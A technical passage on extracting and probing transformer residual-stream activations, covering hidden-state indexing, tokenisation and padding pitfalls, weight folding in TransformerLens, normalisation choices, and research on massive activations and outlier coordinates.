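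Whether the last entry has already passed the final norm depends on the model. Hugging Face warns that `hidden_states[-1]` doesn't always equal `last_hidden_state`, because some models normalise or otherwise process the last state when they return it. The page doesn't list those models, and the answer could change with a new version of the library. It takes a minute to test. Let h be the last entry and U the unembedding. If U · h reproduces the model's logits, h has already passed the norm. If U · Norm(h) reproduces them, it hasn't. (A few models also scale the logits afterwards, and the test has to include that step.)

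Applying the final norm twice can distort the logits in a way that is easy to miss. It would change nothing in the four-coordinate example, because all gains are 1 and the vector already has an RMS of 1. If the final norm instead had a gain of 2 on the first coordinate, the correct output would be (3.2, −0.8, 0.8, 0.4), with logits of 4.0 for A and 1.2 for B. Passing this vector through the norm again would give logits of 4.21 and 0.70. The ranking is the same and the numbers look plausible, but A's probability rises from 0.94 to 0.97.

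If the last entry is normalised, the tuple doesn't contain the raw stream after block 31, and getting it requires a hook on that block. Without the hook, a sweep over all 33 entries compares 32 raw vectors with one normalised vector, and a jump in probe accuracy at the last entry might come from the normalisation rather than block 31.

Recent versions of the library collect the hidden states with built-in hooks on modules of a particular class. According to Hugging Face's *Tracing model intermediate outputs*, these hooks never fire if someone has swapped in a custom class without registering it. The standard loading function updates the hooks for registered replacements, but code that builds a model directly has to do this itself. Counting the hidden states before using them is a quick way to check that none are missing.

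During text generation, the `generate` function returns hidden states grouped first by generation step and then by layer, so `hidden_states[3]` now contains all the layers at the fourth step instead of the output of block 2. With the usual caching, step 0 holds the vectors for the whole prompt and each later step holds the vectors for one token. The first generated token goes through the model at step 1. The last one never does, because generation stops once it is chosen. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* describes an option that avoids this bookkeeping by running the model once more over the prompt and finished answer and saving the activations at every site.

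### Which token to read

A text of 50 tokens has 50 vectors at every stream site, and a probe usually takes one, most often the last token's. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last vector can contain information from the whole text. The model also uses this vector to predict the next token, so it contains a lot about what comes next. That suits the code-correctness probe described earlier, but another probe may be meant to find something else.

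Averaging activations over all tokens makes the result less sensitive to the final word, but it includes early tokens, whose activations are computed from almost none of the text. A single huge coordinate can also dominate the average. If the first token has a value of 1,000 in one coordinate, as happens with massive activations, that token alone shifts the coordinate's mean over 100 tokens by 10.

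With a chat model, a third option is to read the activation at the final marker token of the prompt. The chat template wraps each message in fixed marker tokens, and a prompt normally ends with the markers that open the assistant's turn, so at the final marker the model is about to begin its answer. This marker is also the same token in every example, whereas the user's message might end with a question mark in one class and a full stop in the other. In a model with rotary embeddings, the marker's x₀ is therefore identical across examples, and a probe on it can't do better than always guessing the most common class. If it does, the code is reading the wrong position.

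Finding the right position is difficult because TransformerLens by default puts a beginning-of-sequence token in front of the text. It does this even for models that weren't trained with one, because attention heads tend to attend to position 0 when no other token is relevant. "The cat sat" might then occupy positions 1 to 3 instead of 0 to 2, and code that expects "cat" at position 1 will read "The". The library's documentation attributes most off-by-one errors in position to this setting and recommends turning it off when tokenising a fragment of a longer prompt. Correcting the index doesn't make runs with and without the extra token comparable, because every later token can attend to it, which changes their vectors. The `generate` method ignores the setting and follows the tokenizer's own default, so the same string can have one more token when a researcher records activations than when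 the model writes its answer.

Some tokenizers, including those of OLMo and Apertus, also append an end-of-sequence token. TransformerLens removes it, but anyone using the tokenizer directly has to remove it themselves, or a "last token" probe will read the end marker instead of the last word. Counting the tokens in the first half of a prompt doesn't reliably show where the second half starts, because two strings may be tokenized differently when joined than when separate. Spaces and capitals also matter, so "hello", " hello" and "Hello" are different tokens. Printing the tokens next to their positions for a few examples catches nearly all of these mistakes.

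Padding affects batches. Suppose a program runs a text of 5 tokens together with one of 8, and fills up the shorter text with 3 padding tokens. With padding on the right, its last real token is at position 4 and index −1 returns padding. With padding on the left, index −1 is correct for both texts, but the shorter one now starts at position 3. The attention mask marks real tokens with 1 and padding with 0, so with mᵢ for the mask the correct average is

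h̄ = Σ mᵢ hᵢ / Σ mᵢ

Here the denominator is 5 for the short text and 8 for the long one. With left padding, the model also needs the mask, because otherwise the real tokens attend to the padding before them. A short text should give the same vector, up to rounding, whether it is run alone or in a padded batch.

### Tests for a wrong extraction

Rebuilding the logits, as above, checks the last site. For the sites below it, the update rule itself provides a test. In any block where the stream is a plain sum,

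x′ − x = a + m

where a and m are the vectors that attention and the MLP add. With the raw module outputs of OLMo 2 or Gemma 3 the equation fails, which is a quick way to discover an output norm that one had missed. It also fails for a true post-norm block, where the norm acts on the whole sum.

In a sequential block, y must satisfy y − x = a and x′ − y = m. Checking these differences shows which of the two definitions of `hook_resid_mid` is in use. If the supposed y equals a, the name refers to the attention output.

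These equations don't check the block number or the token, because they hold just as well in block 7 as in block 8 and at every position. Two other comparisons help with that:

- The vector entering block 0 should equal the embedding of the expected token, after adding GPT-2's position vector or multiplying by Gemma's factor where the model does so.
- Replacing the last token of a text should leave the vectors of all earlier tokens unchanged, apart from rounding. If the supposed vector of an earlier token changes, the position is wrong.

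nnterp runs four automatic checks on loading a model: that outputs have the expected shapes, that attention weights sum to 1, that changing an activation changes the output, and that skipping a layer preserves causality. Dumas describes them as sanity checks and warns that subtle bugs can get through. An attention output mistaken for a stream vector would pass the shape check, for example.

When a TransformerLens result differs from Hugging Face's, the cause could be the wrapper or the changes that compatibility mode makes to the weights. Enabling the mode with `no_processing=True` keeps the old names but leaves the weights unchanged. If the difference then disappears, the weight processing caused it; otherwise, it comes from the forward pass or the hooks. The developers keep a test version of GPT-2 in each of these settings for this purpose.

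### Numerical precision

All of these comparisons need a tolerance suited to the number format. Between 512 and 1,024, bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, can represent only multiples of 4. If a stream coordinate is 1,000 and a sublayer adds 1, the result is still 1,000. In the same range, float16, the other 16-bit format, has steps of 0.5, and 32-bit numbers have steps of about 0.00006. The test x′ − x = a + m can therefore fail in bfloat16 even when every site is correct, especially in pre-norm models, whose streams grow large. It is best to run the tests in 32 bits, the default when TransformerBridge loads a model, and then repeat the extraction in the format of the actual experiment to see how far the vectors move. Training a probe on 32-bit activations and applying it to a 16-bit model is risky without this comparison.

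Mixture-of-experts models can turn a small rounding error into a large one. Mixtral's router picks two experts out of eight for each token. If the second- and third-ranked experts score 0.501 and 0.500, an error of 0.002 can reverse their order and send the token through a different MLP. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that, in a half-precision test of Mixtral, the absolute error of the logits relative to the default model had a standard deviation of about 0.002. A few tokens could still have large errors, because the standard deviation is taken over many logits. Recording which experts the router picks in each run would identify the tokens that switched experts. The documentation suggests leaving the weights unprocessed, as TransformerBridge does by default, and using a more precise number format.

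## Probing before or after normalisation

In a pre-norm block, a probe can use either the raw stream vector x or the normalised copy that the next sublayer receives. A linear probe's weights can make up for much of the difference between the two, but not for the division by each token's own standard deviation or RMS.

### What a linear probe can absorb

A probe with weights w and offset c on the output of a LayerNorm computes

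w · LayerNorm(x) + c = Σ wᵢ gᵢ (xᵢ − μ) / s + w · b + c

Let v be the vector with coordinates wᵢgᵢ, after subtracting their mean from each. The score is then

(v · x) / s + k, with k = c + w · b

The gain and the centring are part of v, and the bias is part of k. All three are the same for every token, so a probe on the raw stream can learn them. The standard deviation s differs from token to token, so no fixed v and k can reproduce division by s. For RMSNorm, v is g ⊙ w, k is c, and the divisor is the RMS.

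If two tokens have stream vectors (6, 8, 0, 0) and (60, 80, 0, 0), the vectors have the same direction but norms of 10 and 100. A raw probe that returns "yes" when the first coordinate exceeds 20 gives "no" for the first token and "yes" for the second. RMSNorm with gains of 1 divides the first vector by 5 and the second by 50, so both become (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0), and any probe applied to the normalised vectors gives both tokens the same answer. With its threshold still at 20, the raw probe would answer "no" for every token after normalisation, because no coordinate of a four-dimensional vector can exceed 2 after this RMSNorm.

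How much this matters depends on the offset k and on how much the standard deviation s varies between tokens. A probe on normalised vectors has its boundary where v · x = −k · s, so its threshold scales with the token's standard deviation, whereas a raw probe has one threshold for all tokens. If k is zero, the two probes classify every token identically, although their probabilities still differ. If s is nearly the same for all tokens at a site, normalisation divides by nearly a constant, and the probe can compensate by rescaling its weights. A researcher can measure the spread of s in a few lines of code before choosing between the two conventions.

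A probe on normalised vectors can't recover the length or, with LayerNorm, the mean, because normalisation discards them. In GPT-2 the mean of the stream has no influence on the output, because every sublayer and the unembedding receive a centred copy. A raw probe that relies on the mean is therefore using information the model can't use. The next sublayer can't recover the length either, but the length determines how far later sublayers can turn the vector. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 10 turns a stream vector of length 10 by 45 degrees and one of length 100 by about 6 degrees.

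The absorption argument also assumes that training finds the best weights. Most probes are trained with a penalty on large weights, which makes the gain matter. If the gain on some coordinate is 0.01, a probe on the normalised vector needs a weight 100 times as large as a probe on the raw vector to make the same use of that coordinate. If the penalty is on squared weights, it is 10,000 times as large for that weight.

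The choice doesn't arise in OLMo 2 or in a true post-norm model, where the next sublayer receives the stream itself.

### Syntax probes on GPT-2

Vigneaux and colleagues tested the two conventions on GPT-2 with structural probes, a method from Hewitt and Manning that recovers the grammatical structure of a sentence. In a dependency tree, an edge links each word to the word it depends on. "The black cat slept" has the edges the–cat, black–cat and cat–slept, so "black" and "slept" are two edges apart. The probe is a matrix B with 64 rows, and training adjusts it so that

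‖B(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² ≈ number of edges between words i and j

The method predicts a tree by joining all the words of a sentence with the set of links that has the smallest total distance. The score, UUAS, is the share of predicted edges that are correct, pooled over all sentences and ignoring each edge's direction and grammatical label. If the probe links "black" to "the" instead of "cat" and gets the other two edges right, it scores 2/3 on that sentence.

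Here the bias cancels in the difference between two normalised vectors, and B can absorb the gain and the centring. B cannot absorb the division, which now affects distances instead of a threshold. Our two tokens of norms 10 and 100 are 90 apart in the raw stream but coincide after normalisation.

The probes trained on raw vectors peaked at a UUAS of 0.7755, after attention in block 7 (counting from 0). Those trained on normalised vectors peaked at 0.7741, one site earlier, on that attention sublayer's input vector. The development set has about 34,000 edges, so the peaks differ by roughly 47 edges. Averaged over all sites, the probes trained on normalised vectors scored 0.005 lower, and the gap exceeded 0.015 only at the deepest sites, where the stream's norm grows sharply.

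So for syntax in GPT-2, the choice hardly matters except near the top. But Vigneaux and colleagues trained only one probe per site, so we can't estimate how much the score would vary between training runs, and a difference of 0.0014 could easily be chance. The cause of the larger gaps is also uncertain. If the norm grew equally for all tokens, B could shrink to compensate. A wider spread of norms across tokens would explain the gaps, but so might the training procedure, which used the same initial learning rate and limit of 40 passes through the data at every site, however large the vectors were.

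The result may not hold for other models or other kinds of probe. The GPT-2 model used here has 12 blocks, a width of 768 and LayerNorm, while most current model families use RMSNorm. In models with massive activations, a few tokens have a far higher RMS than the rest, which is when the division matters. A structural probe also has no threshold, so the experiment doesn't test whether an ordinary yes-or-no probe would fail as in the two-token example. Training the probe both before and after normalisation on the model being studied takes little compute and shows directly whether the choice matters.

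### Folding the gain and the bias

Weight folding applies the same algebra to the model's own linear layers. Write n for the centred and rescaled vector before the gain and the bias. A linear layer with matrix W and bias c that follows a LayerNorm computes

W(g ⊙ n + b) + c = W′ n + c′

W′ = W · diag(g) and c′ = c + W b

Here diag(g) is the matrix with the gains on its diagonal, so W′ is W with column i multiplied by gᵢ. Folding replaces W and c with W′ and c′, then sets the norm's gain to 1 and its bias to 0, which leaves the output of the linear layer unchanged.

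In the four-coordinate model with a final gain of 2 on the first coordinate, for example, the last vector before the gain is (1.6, −0.8, 0.8, 0.4), and the row of U for token A is (1, 0, 1, 0). Applying the gain first gives a logit of 3.2 + 0.8 = 4.0. Folding the gain into U changes the row to (2, 0, 1, 0), and its dot product with the vector before the gain is also 4.0.

In a Llama block, folding multiplies the first norm's gain into the query, key and value matrices, and the second norm's gain into G and P, the two MLP matrices that receive the normalised vector. If a model's norm has a bias but its query, key and value layers have none, folding has to create biases for them. GPT-Neo is an example, according to the TransformerLens module *transformer_lens.weight_processing*.

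In practice, folding lets researchers compare weights directly with directions in the normalised stream. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an MLP neuron responds to a probe's direction. The neuron's stored weights multiply a vector that already includes the gain, so the gain distorts their angle to the probe direction. Folding removes this distortion. *further comments*, the TransformerLens developers' notes deriving these steps, makes the more general point that W and g have no separate meaning, since the model only uses their product.

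Folding doesn't remove the division by s, which is non-linear and takes fine-tuning to remove. The notes suggest treating s as a constant in most analyses, since it is one number for a token's whole stream vector. This works for comparing directions within one token, but not for a probe that applies one threshold to many tokens, as the example with norms 10 and 100 shows.

### Centring the weights that write to the stream

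The mean of the stream doesn't affect the output of a LayerNorm model, so one can remove it at the source. Every vector added to the stream comes from an embedding row, an output matrix or an output bias. Subtracting the mean from each embedding row, each column of each output matrix and each output bias therefore gives the stream a mean of zero at every site.

Removing the mean beforehand doesn't change the computation in a pre-norm LayerNorm model, because each norm begins by subtracting the mean anyway. The standard deviation also stays the same, since it depends only on distances from the mean.

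RMSNorm lacks the first step, and its divisor includes the mean:

RMS(x)² = s² + μ²

The last stream vector of the example, (4, −2, 2, 1), has a mean of 1.25 and an RMS of 2.5. Centring turns it into (2.75, −3.25, 0.75, −0.25), whose RMS is 2.165. Even if the sublayers computed the same outputs as before, RMSNorm with gains of 1 would give the same result as LayerNorm on the uncentred vector, and A's probability would fall from 0.77 to 0.56. Centring the writing weights of an RMSNorm model in effect replaces each RMSNorm with a LayerNorm, which the model was not trained with.

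Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*, use this identity to replace LayerNorm with RMSNorm, which takes less computation and gives exactly the same result if the weights before the norm are centred. To see whether centring will work for a given norm, one can trace its input back through additions and multiplications by a constant. Centring works if every path ends at a linear layer or at a layer whose output always has mean zero. If a path ends at something like a ReLU, an extra centring step is needed. Their algorithm checks the same condition in one pass from the model's input to its output, recording whether centring can give each layer's output a mean of zero.

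All the LayerNorms in GPT-2, OPT, BLOOM and Phi passed this check. Converting them made inference 2% to 12% faster with identical outputs. The equivalence can break during training, because dropout sets random coordinates to zero and the remaining ones no longer have a mean of zero, but this doesn't affect a probe on a finished model.

The TransformerLens notes justify centring on the grounds that a LayerNorm precedes everything that takes input from the stream, which is not true of every layout. In OLMo 2, the query, key and value matrices receive the stream directly, so removing its mean would change their outputs even if all the model's norms were LayerNorms.

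A related step centres the weights that take input from the stream by subtracting the mean from each row of W′. This changes nothing downstream in a LayerNorm model, where n has mean zero after folding, but it would change the result with RMSNorm. According to the module's documentation, users should disable both this step and the folding of biases for RMSNorm models.

### Gains that can't move, and gains stored minus one

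OLMo 2 and Gemma also have norms on the outputs of their sublayers, and the gains of these norms can't go into the next linear layer. With n for the normalised attention output before its gain, the stream after attention is

y = x + g ⊙ n

In OLMo 2 the next linear layer computes W y = W x + W · diag(g) · n. The gain g can't be folded into W, because it applies only to n, and replacing W by W · diag(g) would also multiply x by the gain. Gemma has the same problem, although another norm sits between y and the next linear layer.

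Folding the gain backwards into the attention output matrix doesn't work either, because the norm divides by the RMS before applying the gain. For an attention output of (1, 0, −1, 1) and a gain of 2 on the first coordinate, normalising and then applying the gain gives (2.31, 0, −1.15, 1.15). Doubling the first coordinate before normalising gives (1.63, 0, −0.82, 0.82).

open-machine's folded version of Gemma 4 follows this division. Only the gains of the input norms move, into the same matrices as in a Llama block. Some layers reuse the keys and values of other layers, and there the gain of the attention norm goes only into the query matrix. The output norms keep their gains. So does the final norm, because Gemma uses one matrix as both embedding and unembedding. Folding the final gain into it would also change the vectors at the bottom of the stack, though a separate copy of the matrix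 for the output would avoid this.

Gemma models up to Gemma 3 store the gain minus one, so the factor to fold is 1 + weight, and the value to store afterwards is 0 (for Gemma 4 it is 1). If the stored weight is 0.1, the gain is 1.1, and code that folds the stored number would make that column of W 11 times too small.

A test with one random vector catches a mistake in either number. The linear layer should give the same output before and after folding, apart from rounding. open-machine did the folding in 64-bit numbers and found that the outputs agreed to about 10⁻¹⁶.

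### Which probes still work after each step

The steps change different activations, so a probe can still work after one step and fail after another. The table includes two further steps that TransformerLens applies. One moves the value bias into the attention output bias, which is possible because attention weights sum to one, so the value bias adds the same vector to the attention output at every token. The other centres the unembedding, which shifts all logits at a position by the same amount.

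| Step | Valid for | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold gain and bias of input norms and final norm | LayerNorm; RMSNorm (gain only) | normalised vectors | stream, sublayer outputs, queries, keys, values, neurons, logits |
| Centre the weights after a norm | LayerNorm | weights only | all activations |
| Centre the writing weights | pre-norm LayerNorm | stream and sublayer outputs, which lose their mean | normalised vectors, everything inside the sublayers, logits |
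| Fold value biases | any model with value biases | values and the output of each head, by a constant | attention output as a whole, stream |
| Centre the unembedding | any model with a softmax directly after the logits | logits, by one constant per position | all activations before the logits, probabilities |

Folding the gain g and bias b into the next layer's weights changes a probe's input from g ⊙ n + b to n, so a probe trained before folding will generally give wrong scores afterwards. Replacing the probe's weights w with g ⊙ w and adding w · b to its offset corrects the scores exactly. The reverse conversion divides the weights by the gain and works as long as no gain is zero.

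Centring the writing weights is the critical step for a probe on GPT-2's stream. It changes the score by μ times the sum of the probe's weights. The earlier example probe has weights (1, 0, 0, −1), which sum to zero, so it still returns 0.73 for the centred vector. A probe with weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and an offset of −3 gives 4 − 3 = 1 on the raw vector and 2.75 − 3 = −0.25 on the centred one, so its prediction changes from yes to no.

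A probe trained on centred activations can be used on raw ones if the mean of its weight vector w is subtracted from each weight. Its scores then don't depend on the stream's mean, so they are the same on both. A probe trained on raw activations can't be converted exactly for use on centred ones unless its weights already sum to zero, because its scores depend on the mean that centring removes. Otherwise, one has to retrain the probe or record the mean from the unprocessed model.

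In a Llama-type model, valid processing leaves the stream alone, and a stream probe needs no conversion.

### The changed default in TransformerLens 3.0

Up to version 2, TransformerLens by default folded the norms and centred the writing weights and the unembedding when it loaded a model. Since version 3.0, TransformerBridge leaves the weights as they are, which Larson lists among the changes users need to know about. Calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` restores the old processing. The older loader, `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained`, remains in version 3 and still processes the weights by default, according to TransformerLens.

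Two researchers with the same library version and GPT-2 weights can therefore get different stream vectors from a site with the same name. The old loader removes the mean from GPT-2's stream, while a bridge with default settings keeps it. Centring the weights of a probe trained with the old loader, as described above, makes it work on the bridge. Probes on `ln1` or `ln2` outputs need the gain conversion instead.

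Compatibility mode changes the weights in place, and only reloading the model restores them. If a notebook extracts some activations before enabling it and some after, the dataset mixes two conventions without any error message. Saving the processing settings with the activations prevents this. For an RMSNorm model, comparing the output probabilities before and after enabling the mode is also useful, because the flag for centring the writing weights is on by default and centring would be wrong there.

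The documentation describes folding as "mathematically equivalent" but also warns that the logits will no longer match Hugging Face's. Both statements can be true because folding alone changes the logits only by rounding error, while centring the unembedding shifts them by a constant, which the softmax cancels. Comparing log-probabilities is therefore a better way to check a processed model than comparing logits.

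### Do unfolded weights give wrong attributions?

Direct logit attribution divides a logit among the terms of the residual stream. TransformerLens recommends compatibility mode for this and for the logit lens, on the grounds that raw Hugging Face weights produce "different (wrong) attributions". The library's code shows that this is true of one function but not of unfolded weights in general.

The function `logit_attrs`, in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py*, divides each term of the stream by the final norm's scale, first subtracting the term's mean if the model uses LayerNorm. It then takes the dot product with the token's direction, which, according to the function's description, is derived from the unembedding alone. The calculation doesn't apply the final norm's gain, which is correct with folded weights because the unembedding already includes the gain,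 but leaves it out when the weights are raw.

We can calculate the error for token A in the example with a final gain of 2 on the first coordinate:

| Term | Attribution with the gain | Attribution without the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Attention output | 0.4 | 0 |
| MLP output | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Sum | 4.0 | 2.4 |

The model's actual logit is 4.0. Without the gain, attention appears to contribute nothing, although it contributes a tenth of the logit. Multiplying the unfolded row of U by the gain before taking the dot product gives the middle column exactly. The error comes from leaving out the gain, and a researcher who writes the formula out in full can use raw weights. (A LayerNorm's bias adds one more term, U · b, which belongs to no sublayer.)

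The warning is mostly unnecessary for the logit lens in this code, because the library applies the model's complete final norm, including any gain and bias, to each stream vector it prepares for the lens. Multiplying the result by the raw unembedding gives the right logits. Compatibility mode would only shift them by the constant that comes from centring the unembedding.

In either convention, the attributions of all terms, including the biases, should sum to the logit of the model with the same weights. If they don't, a factor is missing.

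## Correcting for large norms and outlier coordinates

In pre-norm models, residual stream vectors tend to get longer from one block to the next, and a few of their coordinates can be hundreds or thousands of times larger than the others. A linear probe can often compensate for the growth in length by rescaling its weights. The outlier coordinates can ruin cosine similarities, averages and some kinds of probe.

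### Why the stream grows

Adding a sublayer output u to a stream vector x changes its length according to

‖x + u‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖u‖² + 2 x · u

The vector gets shorter only if u points against x strongly enough for the last term to outweigh ‖u‖². *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) concludes that addition alone tends to increase the norm unless the outputs systematically oppose the stream. In its experiments, standard models reached norms up to 120 times those of the norm-agnostic design it proposes.

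The stream grows faster when the outputs are larger and, as in the OLMo 2 example, when they point in more similar directions. According to *LayerRoPE* (2026), a 2026 proposal called Attention Residuals claims that the stream grows in proportion to depth. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* proves an upper bound that rises exponentially with depth, but doesn't show that the stream reaches it. Growth would be exponential if each block's output were in fixed proportion to the stream. If each block lengthened the stream by 5%, the stream would be 4.8 times as long after 32 blocks.

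An output of unchanged size barely changes the direction of a long vector, which *SiameseNorm* (2026) describes as a dilution of the deeper blocks' contributions. Training may therefore favour larger outputs from later layers. A pre-norm sublayer also can't scale its output to the length of each token's vector, because the norm on its input removes that length. It can only match the average length, so its output is relatively small for tokens with unusually long vectors.

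Longer vectors need smaller probe weights, so the same penalty setting restrains a probe less at a late site, where the vectors are longer, than at an early one. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) standardises the activations separately at each layer to make comparisons between layers more reliable.

### Why single coordinates stand out

If the architecture gives no coordinate a special role, a large feature should lie in an arbitrary direction and add only about 1/√d of its length to each coordinate, where d is the model's width. At a width of 4,096, a feature of length 1,000 would add about 16 to each. In trained models, some features instead lie almost entirely in one coordinate. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) investigates why.

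They examined a model with 200 million parameters and a width of 1,280, and called a value an outlier if its absolute size exceeded 6. A typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with outliers. They also measured kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the coordinates' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. It is about 3 for a vector in a random direction and higher if a few coordinates dominate. The model's kurtosis was far above 3 but fell to almost exactly 3 when they rotated the vectors at random, so the large values were tied to the model's own coordinates.

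LayerNorm was one suspected cause of the outliers, because it has a separate gain for each coordinate and subtracts the mean. Elhage and colleagues trained a model using RMSNorm with a single gain for all coordinates, so that the normalisation treated every direction alike. The outliers remained and were, if anything, more extreme.

Another possible cause of the outliers was floating-point rounding error, which a model might reduce by keeping large features in their own coordinates. But rotating the trained model's residual stream, and adjusting all its matrices to match, changed the loss by less than training with a new random seed would. Two more models, trained with fixed random rotations between the stream and the sublayers, learned as well as the original, and their streams had a kurtosis of about 3. In the model where all sublayers shared one rotation, the outliers reappeared in the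 coordinates used inside the sublayers. In the model where each sublayer had its own rotation, only weak outliers formed.

That left the Adam optimiser, which divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient, and so depends on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. Elhage and colleagues only tentatively attribute the outliers to Adam, because they reached this explanation by elimination and didn't train a model with another optimiser. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) reports that Park and colleagues have since trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model with an optimiser chosen to avoid this dependence, and that the usual outliers didn't appear.

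### How massive activations appear and disappear

The most extreme values occur at only a few tokens. Sun and colleagues traced these massive activations through the Llama and Qwen models. One or two early MLPs add them to a few coordinates of the residual stream, where they remain through most of the layers. The sublayers in between add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to these coordinates. Near the top, one or more sublayers cancel the massive activations by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign.

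Sun and colleagues number the sublayers from 1, with odd numbers for attention and even numbers for MLPs. The brackets give the corresponding block, counted from 0 as in TransformerLens.

| Model | Sublayers | Injected by | Cancelled by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 (MLP 1) | 62 (MLP 30) |
| Llama 2 13B | 80 | 8 (MLP 3) | 78 (MLP 38), 79 (attention 39) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 (MLPs 3, 4) | 54 (MLP 26), 55 (attention 27) |
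| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 10 (MLP 4) | 90, 92, 94 (MLPs 44, 45, 46), 95 (attention 47) |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 (MLP 6) | 70, 72 (MLPs 34, 35) |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 (MLP 6) | 79 (attention 39) |

In Llama 3 8B, only the last MLP cancels them. In Llama 2 7B, they are present at 58 of the 65 stream sites, all except the first four and last three.

The MLP can produce such values because it multiplies two linear functions of its input h. At the affected tokens, the SiLU function passes its input through almost unchanged, so each output coordinate is roughly a quadratic function of h. In the affected coordinates, a single direction s dominates this function:

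MLP(h)ₖ ≈ λₖ (s · h)²

Here s has length 1 and λₖ is a constant for coordinate k. If the gain is folded into the next matrices, RMSNorm gives h a length of √d, where d is the width. At a width of 4,096, an h along s produces 4,096 λₖ, while an h in a random direction produces about λₖ. The direction s is nearly the same for all affected coordinates, so they become large together and in fixed proportions.

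The first token of a text usually ends up close to s. It can attend only to itself, so each attention sublayer applies the same linear map to it in every text, and the early ones turn its vector towards s. Sun and colleagues placed every vocabulary item at position 0. The share that developed massive activations there ranged from 98.4% in the Qwen2.5 models to 99.93% in the Qwen3 models, and the exceptions were mostly rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed since the start of training. Vocabulary items rarely developed massive activations at later positions, but full stops and newlines can, because in early blocks they attend mainly to themselves.

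Leaving out the beginning-of-sequence token therefore doesn't get rid of massive activations, because the first word of the text takes its place and almost always develops them instead.

These tokens also tend to be attention sinks, which receive a large share of attention whatever they mean. A head's attention weights must sum to one, even when no token is relevant to it. After RMSNorm, all tokens with massive activations have nearly the same vector, with only a few coordinates far from zero. Their keys are therefore nearly the same in every text, which makes these tokens a reliable target for a head with nothing relevant to attend to.

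### The effect of norm placement

Sun and colleagues tested the role of normalisation by training 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models on 100 billion tokens, changing only the normalisation method. Lower perplexity means better prediction. The last column gives the share of heads with an attention sink.

| Normalisation | Largest activation | Perplexity | Heads with a sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 3,818 | 10.1 | 46.0% |
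| Sandwich norm | 520 | 9.8 | 44.7% |
| Sandwich norm with query-key norm | 92 | 10.0 | 42.0% |
| DynamicTanh | 153 | 10.0 | 61.0% |

The third variant normalises the queries and keys instead of the whole attention input, which makes it similar to OLMo 2. DynamicTanh replaces the norm with a tanh function applied to each coordinate separately, so a large coordinate can't shrink the others. In all three variants, the largest activation fell sharply and perplexity didn't get worse. Attention sinks remained common, so they don't require massive activations.

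The size of the largest activations depends on training as well as layout. In the pre-norm model, turning off weight decay (a small shrinkage of all weights at each training step) raised the largest activation to 12,275, while training on twice as many tokens lowered it to 1,848. Sandwich norm still left an activation of 520, which is large enough to distort a probe.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports maxima of about 8,000 for Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 for OLMo 2 7B and Llama-3-8B. The OLMo 2 figure fits the experiment above. The Llama figure is surprising, because Sun and colleagues found massive activations in Llama 3 8B for 99.77% of the vocabulary at position 0. The measurement may have excluded first tokens, which could explain the difference. A reported maximum is hard to interpret without knowing which tokens it covers.

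### Coordinates that are large at every token

*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes another kind of outlier, residual sinks, which are coordinates that are large at nearly every token. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, coordinates 1806 and 1423 exceed 1,000 at the first token, and 1423 is also unusually large at most other tokens. Dropping the first token removes its massive activations but leaves the residual sink in coordinate 1423.

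Residual sinks can also occur without massive activations. Qwen3-Next has a learned gate in its attention, and its largest activation is only 38.5, yet coordinate 1572 is unusually large compared with the others throughout the text. gpt-oss has learned attention sinks that don't belong to any token, and it has no massive activations but still has residual sinks.

Qiu and colleagues argue that these coordinates serve to rescale the others. A large coordinate raises the RMS, so RMSNorm shrinks the others. The learned gains support this explanation. In one of their models, coordinate 304 is a residual sink, and its gain falls as low as 0.004 while most gains stay near 1, so it affects the divisor but contributes little to the norm's output.

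The size of an outlier coordinate depends on where the probe reads the activations. Suppose one of 4,096 coordinates is 1,000 and all the others are 1 or −1. RMSNorm turns the 1,000 into 63.9 before applying the gain, and a gain of 0.004 then reduces it to 0.26. Weight folding moves the gain into the next matrix, so a probe on the normalised vector receives 63.9 instead of 0.26.

The outliers seem to help during training. When Qiu and colleagues clipped the stream of a 2-billion-parameter model at 100 or less, training diverged, and clipping at 1,000 raised the final loss by 0.006. But other mechanisms can replace the outliers. In a model with gated attention, adding a learned gate after each norm reduced the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and slightly improved the loss.

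Qiu and colleagues got much worse results with DynamicTanh than Sun and colleagues did. Training diverged at the baseline's learning rate of 0.0043. It converged at 0.0005, but the final loss was 0.259 higher than the baseline's. Part of the disagreement may come from the learning rates. Sun and colleagues trained both the DynamicTanh model and its baseline at 0.0003, whereas Qiu and colleagues trained the DynamicTanh model at a much lower rate than the baseline.

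### How large coordinates arise in training

It seems odd that training should produce huge values which the next norm divides out again. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the reason in the backward pass, which computes how each weight should change. Gradients flow back along the attention weights, so a token that many later tokens attend to collects gradients from all of them. In the models they measured, the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average of the next 31 tokens'. For y = RMSNorm(x), the gradient of the loss L obeys

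‖∇ₓL‖ ≤ (largest gain) · ‖∇ᵧL‖ / RMS(x)

A token with a large RMS therefore passes less of this gradient back to the stream.

To test whether this encourages massive activations, Chen and colleagues trained a 0.3-billion-parameter model. They weakened the gradients flowing through small value vectors, which are typical of attention sinks, but left the forward computation unchanged. Massive activations shrank considerably, while attention sinks largely remained. This is good evidence that gradients contribute to massive activations, at least in small Llama-like models.

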